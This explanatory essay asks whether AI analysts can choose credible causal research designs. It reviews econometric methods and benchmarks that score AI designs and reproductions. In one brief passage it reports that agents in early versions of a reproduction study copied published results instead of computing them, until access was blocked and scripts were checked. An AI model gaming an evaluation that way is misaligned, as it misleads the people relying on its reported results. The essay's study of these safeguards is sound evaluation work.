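# Open-ended empirical research design as a test of AI research ability

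## Research designs and the claim that AI cannot choose them

Much empirical research in economics, political science and public health tries to measure the effect of one thing on another, such as a training course on employment or a new voting rule on turnout. Researchers can rarely run the ideal experiment, so they look for a comparison in the world that can substitute for it. Their research design is the plan that specifies the comparison, the data and the method of estimation. AI analysts, meaning AI systems that write and run their own code to carry out an empirical analysis without human help, can now do much of the work that follows from a design. Economists and political scientists disagree about whether these systems can also choose the design, and understanding their disagreement requires some idea of why the choice is hard.

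### Causes and correlations

Suppose a town offers a training course to people looking for work, and a year later those who took it are more likely to have jobs than those who did not. The employment figures alone are not enough to tell whether the course worked, because the same correlation would appear if the course were useless and the people who signed up were more energetic and would have found work anyway.

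Statisticians describe the problem with potential outcomes. Each person has two: Y(1), the outcome with the treatment (the usual word for whatever cause a study looks at), and Y(0), the same person's outcome without it. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody ever sees this difference, because a person either takes the course or does not, and one of the two values stays missing for good. Averages fare only a little better. Write D = 1 for people who had the treatment, D = 0 for those who did not, and E[...] for an average over a group. The raw gap between the groups is then a sum of two terms:

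E[Y | D = 1] − E[Y | D = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1] + (E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0])

The first term on the right is the average effect on the people who took the course. The second is selection bias, the gap that would have existed between the groups even if nobody had taken it. A larger sample makes the estimate of the sum more precise but doesn't help separate the two terms.

Effects also vary from person to person, so a study has to say whose effect it is after. The exact quantity it sets out to measure is its estimand, and three estimands come up constantly:

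- The average treatment effect, ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)], covers everyone in the population.
- The average treatment effect on the treated, ATT = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1], covers only those who had the treatment.
- The local average treatment effect, LATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | compliers], covers people who take the treatment when some outside push reaches them and would not take it otherwise.

The ATT and the ATE can differ widely. If a quarter of the town's jobseekers take the course and it raises their chance of a job by 8 percentage points, but it would have had no effect on the rest, the ATT is 8 points and the ATE is 2. Both are correct, but a council deciding whether to make the course compulsory needs the ATE.

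*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026), a set of test questions for AI systems, separates two steps in getting from data to an estimand. The first, identification, is the argument that the available data can reveal the estimand under stated assumptions. This argument rests on the identification strategy, the part of the design that specifies which variation reveals the effect and why. The second step, estimation, is computing a number and its uncertainty from a finite sample. An AI system can get a wrong number because it misunderstood the problem from the start, or because it picked a sound strategy and then made a coding error. A test that scores only the number cannot distinguish these failures. Sawarni and colleagues regard identification as the intellectual core of applied work and estimation as largely technical. That is slightly too simple, since the standard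 regression for comparing places over time can give badly misleading results when the places adopt a policy at different dates. Still, a second person can usually find an estimation mistake by reading the code.

### Five common designs

Most causal studies use one of five designs, or a variant. Each relies on an assumption about the world that lets researchers calculate an unobservable effect from data.

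In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment. Drawing lots for places on the course leaves the two groups alike on average, in energy as in everything else, so selection bias drops out and the raw gap is the effect:

ATE = E[Y | D = 1] − E[Y | D = 0]

The key assumption is that assignment is independent of the potential outcomes, and the random draw ensures this. Bias can still enter after assignment if, for example, trainees who found no job stop answering the follow-up survey, because the remaining trainees will look more successful than the full group was.

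Where nobody drew lots, a researcher can adjust for observed variables. This means comparing trained and untrained people who share the same measured characteristics X, such as age and work history, and then averaging those gaps over the population:

ATE = average over X of (E[Y | D = 1, X] − E[Y | D = 0, X])

The assumption is that among people with the same X, who takes the course is as good as random, and that both groups include every sort of person. It fails if people who take the course differ in an unmeasured trait such as energy. Adjusting for too much can also distort the estimate. If the course works by giving people a certificate, comparing only people with the same certificates removes the effect under study. Choosing X therefore requires knowing what causes what. Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024), in *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, tested whether language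 models had that knowledge, using a heart-drug trial for which experts had published lists of confounders, the variables that influence both treatment and outcome. The models picked the experts' confounders only slightly more often than other variables, and their answers changed with the order of the multiple-choice options, even though their training data included text about the right answers. The models tested are two years old and long superseded, so the study is only historical evidence.

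Difference-in-differences gives up on finding groups that are alike and asks only that they move alike. It compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one:

ATT = (E[Y_post | D = 1] − E[Y_pre | D = 1]) − (E[Y_post | D = 0] − E[Y_pre | D = 0])

Suppose employment rises from 60% to 66% in a region that introduces the training course, and from 58% to 61% in a neighbouring region without it. The treated region's 6-point rise includes any change that would have happened anyway, and the final 5-point gap between the regions includes the treated region's initial 2-point lead. The difference-in-differences estimate is (66 − 60) − (61 − 58) = 3 points. It uses the neighbour's 3-point rise to forecast that the treated region would have reached 63% without the course, rather than 66%.

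The 63% figure depends on the assumption of parallel trends, which is that employment would have changed by the same amount in both regions without the course. This assumption would fail if, for example, the treated region set up the course because a large factory had just closed, and employment was due to recover by 5 points anyway. Employment would then have reached 65% without the course, so the true effect would be 1 point. Researchers look for such problems by checking whether the regions followed similar trends in earlier years. Similar trends are reassuring, but they don't prove that the assumption held in the year the course began, because the reason the course began that year may also have caused employment in the two regions to diverge.

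An instrumental variable is an outside push, Z, that changes who gets the treatment and affects the outcome in no other way. The effect is the push's influence on the outcome divided by its influence on the treatment:

LATE = Cov(Y, Z) / Cov(D, Z)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities move together. When Z is a simple yes or no, this is just one difference in averages over another. Take the question whether voting once makes people more likely to vote again. A campaign sends a mailing to randomly chosen citizens. Turnout in that election is 10 points higher among those who got it, and turnout in a later election is 2 points higher. So for every hundred people on the mailing list, ten voted who otherwise would have stayed at home, and two extra people voted the next time. If the mailing worked on later turnout only through those ten first votes, the estimate is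 2 / 10 = 0.2: voting once raised the chance of voting again by 20 percentage points, among the people whom the mailing moved.

The division relies on four assumptions. The push must change the treatment, be unrelated to the potential outcomes, and not drive anyone away from the treatment. The fourth assumption, the exclusion restriction, causes the most trouble in practice because it requires that the push affect the outcome only through the treatment. If some people kept the mailing on the fridge and it reminded them at the later election, the restriction fails, but the turnout figures look the same. Dividing by a tenth multiplies any effect through another route by ten, so if the reminder accounts for one of the two points, the estimate is 0.2 when the true effect is 0.1.

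Regression discontinuity uses a threshold. Suppose applicants to the course get a score, the running variable, and those at or above a cutoff c get a place. People just above and just below the line should be much alike, so a jump in employment at the line is the effect of the course:

effect at c = (limit of E[Y | X = x] as x falls to c) − (limit of E[Y | X = x] as x rises to c)

Here X stands for the score. The design assumes continuity, meaning that without the course, average employment would have varied smoothly with the score across the cutoff. This assumption fails if caseworkers raise promising applicants' scores from just below the cutoff to just above it. Where the cutoff only raises the probability of a place, the researcher divides the jump in the outcome by the jump in that probability, the same calculation as in the mailing example. In both cases, the estimate applies to people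 near the cutoff, who may be very different from the rest.

Outside randomised trials, the decisive assumption concerns something the data do not contain, so a researcher has to defend it from knowledge of the setting, such as why the factory closed or who handled the scores. Natural experiments, the accidents of policy or geography that happen to split people into comparable groups, are also scarce. The political scientist Andy Hall (2026) points out in *The 100x Research Institution* that computing power cannot create them, so someone has to know of one or notice it.

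### The claim, and two others that resemble it

Stated in falsifiable form, the claim is that AI, given an open question, cannot choose a research design that experts would find at least as credible as a competent researcher's.

An open question here means a task that leaves the design, and sometimes the data, to whoever takes it on. The claim specifies "credible" designs because AI can already produce designs of some kind. The abstract of an International Health Economics Association (IHEA) webinar, *Evaluating the Econometric Estimations of AI Agents*, describes coding agents that already download data, think up questions and designs, choose estimators and interpret the results. The claim relies on expert judgment because nobody knows the true effect for most open questions. Informed opinion is the best standard available, though experts disagree and are sometimes wrong. The comparison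 is with a "competent researcher" because designs in leading journals have survived years of revision and refereeing, and an AI system could consistently do worse than those while matching what an ordinary good economist would propose in a week. The claim is about a rate over many questions, for particular systems at a particular date, so a single excellent or terrible proposal does not settle it.

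People often confuse the claim that AI cannot choose a research design with the claim that it cannot execute a design somebody else has chosen. In *On AI for Quantitative Social Science*, the political scientist Rainey (2026) distinguishes two qualities of a good analysis: it is principled, meaning the researcher made reasonable decisions, and implemented, meaning the researcher carried them out. An AI analyst can flawlessly implement a design that makes no sense.

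There is now strong evidence that AI can carry out a given research design. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran an AI workflow over the data and code behind 4,452 articles from five economics journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices, cut the computing time of a calculation more than tenfold in 496, and developed a new extension in 923. Hall had an AI coding assistant redo and extend his 2020 study of voting by mail, which took under an hour and cost about ten dollars. An independent auditor found that the assistant had coded the timing of the policy correctly for 29 of 30 California counties, though it missed some races and documented its work poorly. In both projects the AI worked from an existing design, and the extensions that Schwartz and colleagues counted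 kept to the original article's goals and assumptions.

The other related claim is that AI cannot find questions worth asking. The econometrician Andrews (2026), in *Some Thoughts on AI and Research*, wrote in April that the models of the time were largely bad at "taste, judgement, and problem selection" and merely OK at coding, writing and proofs. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes an *Economist* report on an experiment that compared AI-written papers with published ones and found that they differed mostly in ideas and little in execution. This may not mean that AI is bad at design, because design does not fit neatly into either category. A clever instrument is an idea, but choosing a sensible comparison group could count as execution. A system might also choose excellent designs for dull questions, which would not show up in a test that gives one grade for the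 whole study.

### Why design choice might hold out

The fullest case for expecting design to resist automation comes from *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, a November 2026 lecture by the Yale economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026). He divides knowledge work into production (can we produce the output?), verification (is it correct?) and judgement (was it what we wanted?). AI has drastically reduced the time and effort that production takes. In the training example, an AI analyst can produce the 3-point estimate in a minute or two, and a colleague can verify the subtraction. Verification also includes checking whether the neighbouring region was a fair comparison, which no calculation can settle. Deciding whether the effect in that one region is the effect the council needed to know is a matter of judgement.

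In his slides for a summer conference, *New tools for research in the age of AI* (2026), he says that tasks suit AI when the results are easy to check, and that when checking is difficult, people should work alongside the system instead of handing the task over. He calls identification "hard + taste-based". The slides also describe an AI agent that rebuilt a published study of mortgage lending on newer public data in about three hours, which he thinks was easy because the agent had existing work to follow. In *Research in the Time of AI* (2026), he lists what language models do not replicate, "at least not yet": a sense of which questions matter, taste for what makes a design credible, and enough familiarity with an institution to know where its data are misleading.

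According to a summary of Goldsmith-Pinkham's post *AI One-Shot Papers*, nearly 74% of the papers from APE, a platform that generates policy evaluations automatically, mention difference-in-differences at least three times, against about 35% of working papers from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. His explanation is that the method looks like a recipe (find a policy, find places without it, subtract twice), while the hard part, parallel trends, takes judgement. The APE papers do favour the method, but this is weak evidence of bad choices, because a count of methods cannot show whether the design suited the question. Human researchers have also been using the method more. *Tracking the Credibility Revolution across Fields*, also by Goldsmith-Pinkham, finds that difference-in-differences accounts for most of the growth of such methods outside applied microeconomics.

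Practitioners tend to reserve the choice of method for people. Guglielmone Nemi (2026), head of engineering for Amazon's central economics team in Europe, reports in *Solving the Right Problem* that everyone on the team uses coding agents. Its economists may discuss twenty variations of a design with an agent in an afternoon, but they never delegate the choice of method or the identification strategy, and they immediately reject tools that software engineers build to pick a method automatically. The reason he gives is that people who do not know why they framed a problem in a certain way cannot tell whether the output is getting them closer to what they need. *Agentic Workflows for Economic Research* (2025) likewise leaves the choice of estimator to the economist and has the agent run it and report diagnostics. The econometrician Medeiros (2026) tells economists in *Machine Learning, Artificial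 Intelligence, and Natural Language Processing* that AI does not replace identification, theory or validation.

Much of this concerns responsibility more than ability. Guglielmone Nemi's argument would still hold even if the agent's designs were better than the economists', because somebody has to answer for the result. It is a good reason to keep a person in charge, but it provides little evidence about whether AI can choose research designs.

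Keeping a person in charge may also be difficult in practice. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a randomised trial in which 50 practitioners of causal inference analysed data with an AI agent and then recommended a policy. Each of four analytical decisions had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer when they had to justify their choices. Because both options were always defensible, the trial does not show whether the agent chooses well, but it suggests that in many offices where the scientist is officially responsible for identification, the agent already decides much of it.

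### Why it may already be falling

Opinions have changed quickly as the models have improved. In August 2025, *AI Agents for Economic Research* (Korinek 2025) still described AI agents as "not yet capable of independent investigation" and advised economists to supervise them like research assistants. In January 2026, Hall thought that AI would make skill in research design more valuable, and listed it first among the things young researchers should learn. By November he had evidence against this view. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) report that graders preferred the newest models' designs to those of a leading political scientist's published papers, but mostly did not prefer the models' questions. In *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists*, the economist Serafin Grundl (2026) found that AI systems and human economists arrived at similar median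 estimates when given the same causal tasks.

Goldsmith-Pinkham's lecture came out in the same month as Hall's result, and both may be right about what they describe. Hall's graders read proposals, and a proposal can name a plausible cutoff and a sensible running variable even if caseworkers were adjusting the scores. Only someone who knows the programme or has opened the data would discover that.

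## Deciding what the task leaves open and what it hides

The person who writes the task decides how much of a study to give an AI analyst, including whether it can open the data. A score is hard to interpret without knowing what the task writer provided and withheld.

### Four levels of freedom

A test could pose the training-course question in four ways, each of which leaves more to the AI analyst than the one before:

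1. The task supplies the question, the data and the design. The AI analyst learns that it should compare the two regions by difference-in-differences, writes the code and returns 3 points.
2. The task supplies the question and the data. The AI analyst receives employment records for a dozen regions and has to decide which comparison could show whether the course worked.
3. The task supplies only the question. The AI analyst has to find out which records exist, and may come across a list of applicants' scores and a cutoff for places.
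4. The task supplies a subject, such as employment policy, and the AI analyst chooses the question too.

Real projects also fall in between. Schwartz and colleagues cite work by Muravyev, who used a language model to rebuild the main results of 1,328 finance articles from the underlying databases. The articles supplied the designs, but there was no ready-made dataset. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues gave the AI both the method and the data. An April version of that paper ends with a list of harder tasks, in which the AI would have to recover missing data, infer the method from the question alone, or try to falsify the identification assumptions.

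Giving the AI analyst the data makes scoring easier, but a dataset assembled for one study often hints at that study's design. For example, a column of application scores next to a column of places awarded suggests regression discontinuity. If the analyst has to find the data itself, it must first discover that the scores exist, which is closer to what researchers do. But it may then fail for reasons that have little to do with research design, such as a login page or a licence fee.

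Letting an AI system choose the question as well makes the results harder to interpret. Economists often pick a question because they have already found a natural experiment that answers it, and an AI system could do the same by looking for a lottery and studying whatever the lottery affected. It would get high marks for design without showing that it could handle a question somebody else needed answered. Hall and Myers's graders could tell the two skills apart only because they judged questions and designs separately.

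### Why a test needs a run with the design supplied

Suppose an AI analyst gets the question and the data, and reports that the course lowered employment by 4 points when the reference answer is a rise of 3. It may have compared the region with a poorly matched neighbour, or it may have picked the right neighbour and subtracted the wrong way round. The second run helps distinguish these by giving the same model the same data and budget, plus the reference design. If the model now reports a rise of 3, the first failure probably came from the design. If it is still wrong, the first run is weak evidence about the model's ability to design a study, because the model gets the number wrong even with the right design.

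Over many tasks, the logic is roughly this:

P(right answer) = P(sound design) × P(right answer | sound design)

The control run estimates the last factor. An AI analyst that succeeds in 30% of open runs and 50% of control runs has chosen a sound design about 60% of the time. Without the control run, a reader might mistake the 30% for its design skill. The formula assumes that an unsound design never produces the right number, but Sawarni and colleagues found that their model often reached a reasonable estimate from an incorrect specification. The formula also assumes that a supplied design is as easy to code as the model's own.

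A single pair of runs is not enough, because results vary when agents repeat a task. When Kohler and colleagues had the same agents repeat the same tasks, 25 to 32% of the paired coefficients differed by more than 1.96 of the original standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The budget matters too. One model, GPT-5.4, matched the sign of 75% of published coefficients in one scaffold (the software that lets a model read files and run code) and 91% in another. In the April version, the better scaffold took 35 minutes and cost $7.54 per paper, against 8 minutes and $1.11 for the other. If the control run gets more time than the open run, the difference between their results no longer reflects design alone.

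### What AI does when the design is fixed

The control run would be unnecessary if AI coded every supplied design perfectly, and AI is getting close on short tasks. In *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) gave six models 40 tasks in Stata, R and Python, the languages economists mostly use. The models succeeded 84% of the time as chatbots that wrote a script and stopped, and 97% of the time as agents that could run the script, revise it and decide when to stop. Most of the gain came from the chance to revise. In an earlier version of the paper that covered two models, the rates were 79% and 97%.

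Agent runs cost 3.4 times as much, though an extra correct answer still cost between $0.02 and $1.13. The agents eliminated almost all the loud failures, where the script crashes or leaves out a result, but only about half of the silent ones, where it runs and returns a wrong value. Most of the remaining failures are therefore silent. In an open-ended test, someone has to read the code to tell a silent coding failure from a bad design.

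Reproducing a whole paper is harder than reproducing a single task in it. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (June 2026) compared two agents on the replication materials of 54 papers, with three runs each, and counted a paper as reproduced only if every task in it was correct. By that standard, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 reproduced all the papers with Python code, 75% of those with R code and 71% of those with Stata code. Codex with GPT-5.3 reproduced 25%, 42% and 29%, partly because it often failed to execute the code. In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) set a narrower target of up to three instrumental-variable estimates per study. Their workflow succeeded for 87% of 92 studies, and they trace the failures to incomplete replication materials.

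Kohler and colleagues had agents reproduce published results without the original code. They chose 48 papers in economics and political science whose results human checkers had already reproduced. A language model extracted each paper's methods and blanked out the numbers in its tables, and agents then had to fill in the tables using the methods description and the original data. Across seven combinations of model and scaffold, the agents matched the sign of 75 to 91% of the coefficients they produced, compared with 68% for always guessing "positive". The best combination put more than 80% of its coefficients within 1.96 standard errors of the published value and got over 40% almost exactly right. These figures somewhat overstate the agents' performance because they leave out the coefficients the agents left blank, about a fifth on average.

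Where the numbers differed, another AI agent compared the two sets of code to find the cause. It most often attributed the difference to the paper, which had left out or contradicted something that the authors' code did. One paper, for example, did not say which number in the data stood for the Democrats, and one agent assumed 100 while another correctly assumed 200. The reproducing agent's own errors were the second most common cause, and they were a minor share for the strongest agents. This breakdown is only rough, because human auditors confirmed that 49 of 53 flagged differences were real but agreed with only 33 of 49 verdicts about the cause, and were unsure about ten more.

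*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) found the same problem when agents reanalysed international survey data. It traces most of the misses it examined to facts that appeared only in the original authors' code. In one survey wave, for instance, the income variable used the value 999,996 for people who had not answered, and neither the article nor its supplement mentions this. Such gaps changed the sample by up to about 1,000 respondents from one run to the next. A published methods section is therefore usually too vague to serve as the supplied design. The control run needs the level of detail found in the code, or its result will depend partly on luck.

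Schwartz and colleagues worked on the largest scale. They had the original code and used every replication package available since 2000 from the five top-ranked general-interest economics journals. Their workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles, or 78% of the total. That figure is not the share of articles with wrong conclusions, because one mismatch anywhere in an article or its appendix was enough for a flag, whether it came from an author's slip, an incomplete package or a misreading by the workflow. This standard is far stricter than Xu and Yang's, which used three estimates per study, and that probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

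The workflow also did work that few referees have time for. It found that dropping a single unit from the data changed a reported estimate by more than 100% in 963 of 1,908 articles. It rewrote calculations to run faster in 1,535 articles and found a better mathematical formulation or algorithm in 1,324.

Older results look very different. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) reports that AI-led teams using earlier versions of ChatGPT did worse than the other teams at reproducing published findings. Models' coding ability has improved so quickly that a control run from last year cannot replace one with the model under test.

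### Wording that gives the design away

A test question can leave the choice of research design open but still reveal the design through its wording. One sample question from CausalReasoningBenchmark is about a real mailing campaign like the one in the earlier voting example. It asks how voting in a 2007 municipal election affected turnout in a primary two months later, among people whose "turnout is changed by the study's experimental encouragement".

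The phrase reveals almost all of the answer. "Experimental" implies that somebody randomised something, and "encouragement" is the textbook word for a push that people can ignore, which implies an instrumental variable. The restriction to people whose turnout changed is the definition of a local average treatment effect. The model then only has to find the instrument, and the description of the data includes a column of mailing groups. A correct answer shows that the model can interpret the vocabulary, but not that it would have proposed using a mailing campaign to study voting habits. Sawarni and colleagues report that a model named the right strategy for 81% of their questions, but some of that score reflects reading comprehension.

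They had used AI to check the questions for giveaways several times, so carelessness doesn't explain the ones that remained. A numerical score needs a fixed estimand, and here the estimand is an effect on people who respond to the mailing, which is hard to specify without mentioning the mailing. A neutral version, such as "Does voting once make people more likely to vote again?", would hide the instrument but allow several correct answers for different groups of people.

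A question's wording can also mislead. In 24 questions about home visits to young children, the model answered that the study was a randomised trial, but the reference design adjusted for 25 background variables. Sawarni and colleagues think the word "assignment" in the question caused the error. They scored these answers as failures to identify the strategy, but plainer wording might have produced a different answer.

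### Remembering the published study

Even a neutral question fails as a test if the model's training data contained the answer. That data can include a published paper, its abstract, its code, and the lecture notes and blog posts that discuss it. A model trained on any of these might link "voting habits" with "randomised mailing" and propose the published design without working it out.

One common check is to give the model the beginning of a passage from the paper and see whether it can continue word for word, as one team did in a study of a futures market. If it can, it has memorised the text. Failure is only weak evidence that the model doesn't know the research design, because a design can be as short as "they used the mailing as an instrument", and the model may remember that without being able to recite the paper. It may also have learned the design from a summary with entirely different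 wording.

A better check uses studies that came out after the model's training data ends. Kohler and colleagues compared five papers from before that date with five from after it and found no significant difference for either of two agents. Scores were slightly higher on the later papers. With ten papers, though, the comparison could have detected only a very large difference. Kohler and colleagues add that memorised results would be hard to exploit in their task because the agents had to produce working code that computed the numbers. This argument is reasonable for reproduction but not for design, where remembering one sentence from a paper could be enough to give an agent the answer.

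Agents can also look up the answer. In early versions of Kohler and colleagues' system, agents that could see the published results often copied them. The final version barred them from the paper and its code, scanned their file and web access for violations, and checked their scripts for numbers typed in by hand.

### CausalVerify

In *CAUSALVERIFY*, Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) combine most of these safeguards in one benchmark and openly report where the safeguards failed. The benchmark contains descriptions of 259 real economics papers, 100 synthetic datasets, and 23 pairs that each match a real paper with a synthetic dataset of the same structure. It covers difference-in-differences, instrumental variables, regression discontinuity and event studies, which measure how an outcome such as a share price moves around a dated event. Every task states the question, data and setting, and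 Zhang and colleagues say they do not test design selection under ambiguous real-world constraints.

For each of the 259 papers, a model reads the research question, the data description and the background, and must identify the type of design. The descriptions omit method names. Four language models voted on the correct labels, and two of them, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were also tested. GPT-4o scored highest, with 88.8% agreement, but this is weaker evidence of its ability because it helped choose the labels.

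A human annotator labelled 30 of the papers without seeing the models' votes. The annotator agreed with the models on all nine papers where at least three of the four models had voted the same way, but on only nine of the 16 where just two had. Agreement on whether the effect was positive or negative was poor (a kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

An internal audit of 18 descriptions found that more than half still contained identification arguments or results from the source paper, even with the method names deleted. For instance, the invented sentence "families just above the income limit closely resemble those just below it" names no method, but an economist would recognise regression discontinuity. Zhang and colleagues found the same fault in 21 of the 23 paired tasks and rewrote those before running the main comparison.

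Each pair involves up to three separate sessions with a model:

1. The model reads the description and commits to a design, including the estimand, the comparison group and the assumptions. The software stores a hash of the answer, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the text. The model has seen no data at this point.
2. A new session gives the model its own design and the column names of the synthetic dataset. It writes a script, which then runs on 20 versions of the data.
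3. A third session repeats the second with the reference design in place of the model's own.

A run counts as a success if both the estimate b and its standard error SE are close to the reference values b* and SE*:

|b − b*| < 0.5 × SE* and 0.8 ≤ SE / SE* ≤ 1.25

Across nine models, success rose from 15.0% with the models' own designs to 51.5% with the reference designs. This 36.5-point gain can't be attributed to better design alone, because the third session also supplied details such as units, sample rules and the formula for the standard error. AI agents had separately reviewed whether each model's own design was acceptable. If the gain came mainly from replacing bad designs, it should be larger where the original design had failed this review, but it was 25 points there and 40 points where the design had passed. This may be partly because models with good designs are also better coders,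 but the extra details clearly mattered.

The 48.5% that failed even with the reference design probably reflects the test conditions more than the models' grasp of econometrics. Each model had one attempt, a strict length limit and only a few software libraries. When a model's scripts ran in both sessions, 98.5% of the runs with the reference design were correct. Scripts that don't run are the loud failures that Galiani and colleagues' agents almost eliminated by running and revising their code.

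Zhang and colleagues got a cleaner result from a small pilot, in which they ran six of the pairs with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than the GPT-5 in the main panel. Every run with the reference design succeeded, but the model succeeded on only three of the six with its own design. On a task from Dell's study of the mita, a forced-labour system in colonial Peru, the model's code ran on all 20 datasets but gave the wrong answer every time, because the model had chosen a different running variable and unit of analysis. Since the control run with the reference design succeeded, this failure can be attributed to the model's design.

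On the fifth task, the estimates were about 1,055 times too large because the instructions did not make the units clear. Zhang and colleagues attributed the error to the benchmark and excluded the result. On the sixth, the model committed to an event study that needed at least 120 days of earlier share prices, but the synthetic data covered only 60 days. The design closely followed the published paper's, so the model may have memorized it.

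Judging the designs was difficult too. At first, the reviewers found that 23 of 187 designs (12%) matched the reference on every critical point. The number rose to 140 (75%) after Zhang and colleagues stopped penalising models for details that the task description did not mention. They made these decisions after reading the verdicts, but without knowing which model had written which design. They base no claims on the 75% figure.

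The 100 synthetic datasets test something narrower, namely whether a model can write code that runs and lands within 50% of the reference estimate. Each model had one attempt per dataset:

| Model | Code ran (of 100) | Estimate correct (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94 | 88 |
| GPT-5 | 76 | 72 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 59 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51 | 50 |
| o3 | 50 | 46 |
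| Qwen3-235B | 35 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32 | 32 |
| Kimi | 45 | 10 |

The scores are low partly because the length limit cut off 55 of Gemini's 100 answers. The panel also contains none of the newest models. Among the seven models that Zhang and colleagues tested first, 15.5% of the scripts that ran still gave wrong answers, and 27.2% did if the estimate had to be within 10% of the reference. In an earlier trial, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model made the same mistake in a regression discontinuity, and both returned 5.075 instead of the reference value of 1.428. Agreement between models from different companies is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right.

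The reference designs are biased toward Claude models. Agents from the Claude family drafted them and built the synthetic data, and the two Claude models did best with them. Excluding those two models, the gain from the reference design was still 30 points on the original 23 pairs. Zhang and colleagues later built six more pairs, and on the last two pairs, where they had fixed every detail in advance, the whole gain came from the Claude models.

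### What the safeguards cost

Each of these protections makes the task less like research. An editor has to cut the identification argument from the description, but that argument rests on facts about the setting that a researcher uses to judge a design. A careful editor would keep "the ministry set the cutoff after applications closed" and delete "so applicants could not manipulate their scores". Many facts are harder to separate from the conclusion, and if the editor cuts too much, the AI analyst has to guess the setting from the column names.

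Using only recent studies makes the AI less likely to answer from memory, but there are few of them, other researchers have had little time to find their mistakes, and they lose this advantage once a newer model has trained on them. Blocking the web stops an agent from looking up the paper but also from looking for data, so a test that asks the agent to find its own data has to allow searching and then check what the agent read.

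An analyst who commits to a design before seeing the data can't keep adjusting it until the result looks good. Researchers running trials often make this commitment in a pre-analysis plan. With existing records, however, they normally check first which years and variables are available. The model whose design called for 120 days of share prices would have noticed the problem within a minute of looking. A test could let the AI analyst inspect the columns and dates but not the outcomes, which would keep most of the protection against adjusting the design to fit the result.

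Synthetic data protect against memorised results, because the test builder can plant an effect of any size or sign. A model could still remember the design of the paper the data are based on, and Zhang and colleagues accept that models may recognise the paper. Synthetic data also remove the hardest part of the job. In a synthetic version of the training example, employment in the two regions would follow parallel trends because someone programmed it that way, so an AI analyst could get full marks without considering why one region started its course that year.

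## Scoring AI against the designs of published studies

Published studies are the easiest source of reference designs. A test builder picks a study with public data, gives an AI model the research question without the method, and compares the model's design with the one in the paper. If the answers follow a fixed format, a program can mark them, and the builder can repeat the test on each new model.

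The format breaks a design into fields. With the two regions from the training-course example, the marking could look like this:

| Field | Reference design | Model's answer | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Difference-in-differences | Difference-in-differences | Yes |
| Estimand | ATT | ATE | No |
| Treatment | Training course | Training course | Yes |
| Outcome | Employment rate | Employment rate | Yes |
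| Group variable | Region | Region | Yes |
| Time variable | Year | Year | Yes |
| Controls | None needed | None | Yes |

The model in this example found the right comparison and would compute the correct effect of 3 points. Its only error was to call this the ATE, which would also cover the neighbouring region, when it is the effect in the region that introduced the course. Markers might disagree about whether this is a near miss or a failure, and benchmark builders have made different choices about how to score such answers.

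### CausalReasoningBenchmark

The current version of CausalReasoningBenchmark has 174 questions on 139 datasets. 120 of the questions come from 73 political science papers, and the other 54 come from three causal inference textbooks. Sawarni and colleagues found the papers through three large projects in which other researchers reanalyzed data from published studies. One project covered instrumental variables, another covered regression discontinuity, and the third covered studies that follow the same units over time. Sawarni and colleagues kept papers with a clear and defensible identification strategy and enough documentation to rebuild the analysis.

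For each question, the model gets a data file and a description of the columns and the setting. It returns a design, an estimate and a standard error. Every design must name the strategy, estimand, treatment, outcome and controls, and three of the strategies need extra fields:

- An instrumental-variable design must name the instrument and state whether it was a randomised encouragement.
- A regression discontinuity must name the running variable and the cutoff.
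- A difference-in-differences design must name the variables that mark the groups and the time periods.

The model's list of control variables must include the smallest set that the reference design needs and leave out anything that would bias the estimate, such as the certificate that the training course awards. Other control variables are optional. The remaining fields must match the reference exactly, and a design passes only if every field is right.

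GPT-5.3, an OpenAI model from early 2026, named the right strategy for 141 of the 174 questions (81.0%), but only 66 of its designs (37.9%) passed. Even so, 145 of its estimates (83.3%) fell inside the reference estimate's 95% confidence interval, so at least 79 answers combined a failing design with an estimate inside that interval. Wide intervals may explain some of these. If the reference estimate is 3 points with a standard error of 2, for example, the interval runs from −0.9 to 6.9, and an estimate of zero would fall inside it. Many of the failing designs also may not really have been wrong.

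The all-or-nothing rule also turns small error rates on individual fields into a high overall failure rate. On an earlier version with 173 questions, Sawarni and colleagues reported how often GPT-5, from August 2025, got each field right: 95.4% for the outcome, 87.9% for the extra fields, 84.4% for the strategy, 80.3% for the treatment, 69.9% for the controls and 61.3% for the estimand. If errors in the six fields were independent, the pass rate would be the product of these rates, or 24%. The actual rate was 30.1%. With independent errors, even a model that got each field right 95% of the time would fail more than a quarter of its designs.

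GPT-5's results by design, also on the earlier version, were:

| Reference design | Strategy right | Whole design right | Median error in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression discontinuity | 41 of 44 (93%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 12.1% |
| Instrumental variable | 19 of 22 (86%) | 6 of 22 (27%) | 21.5% |
| Difference-in-differences | 55 of 67 (82%) | 17 of 67 (25%) | 18.2% |
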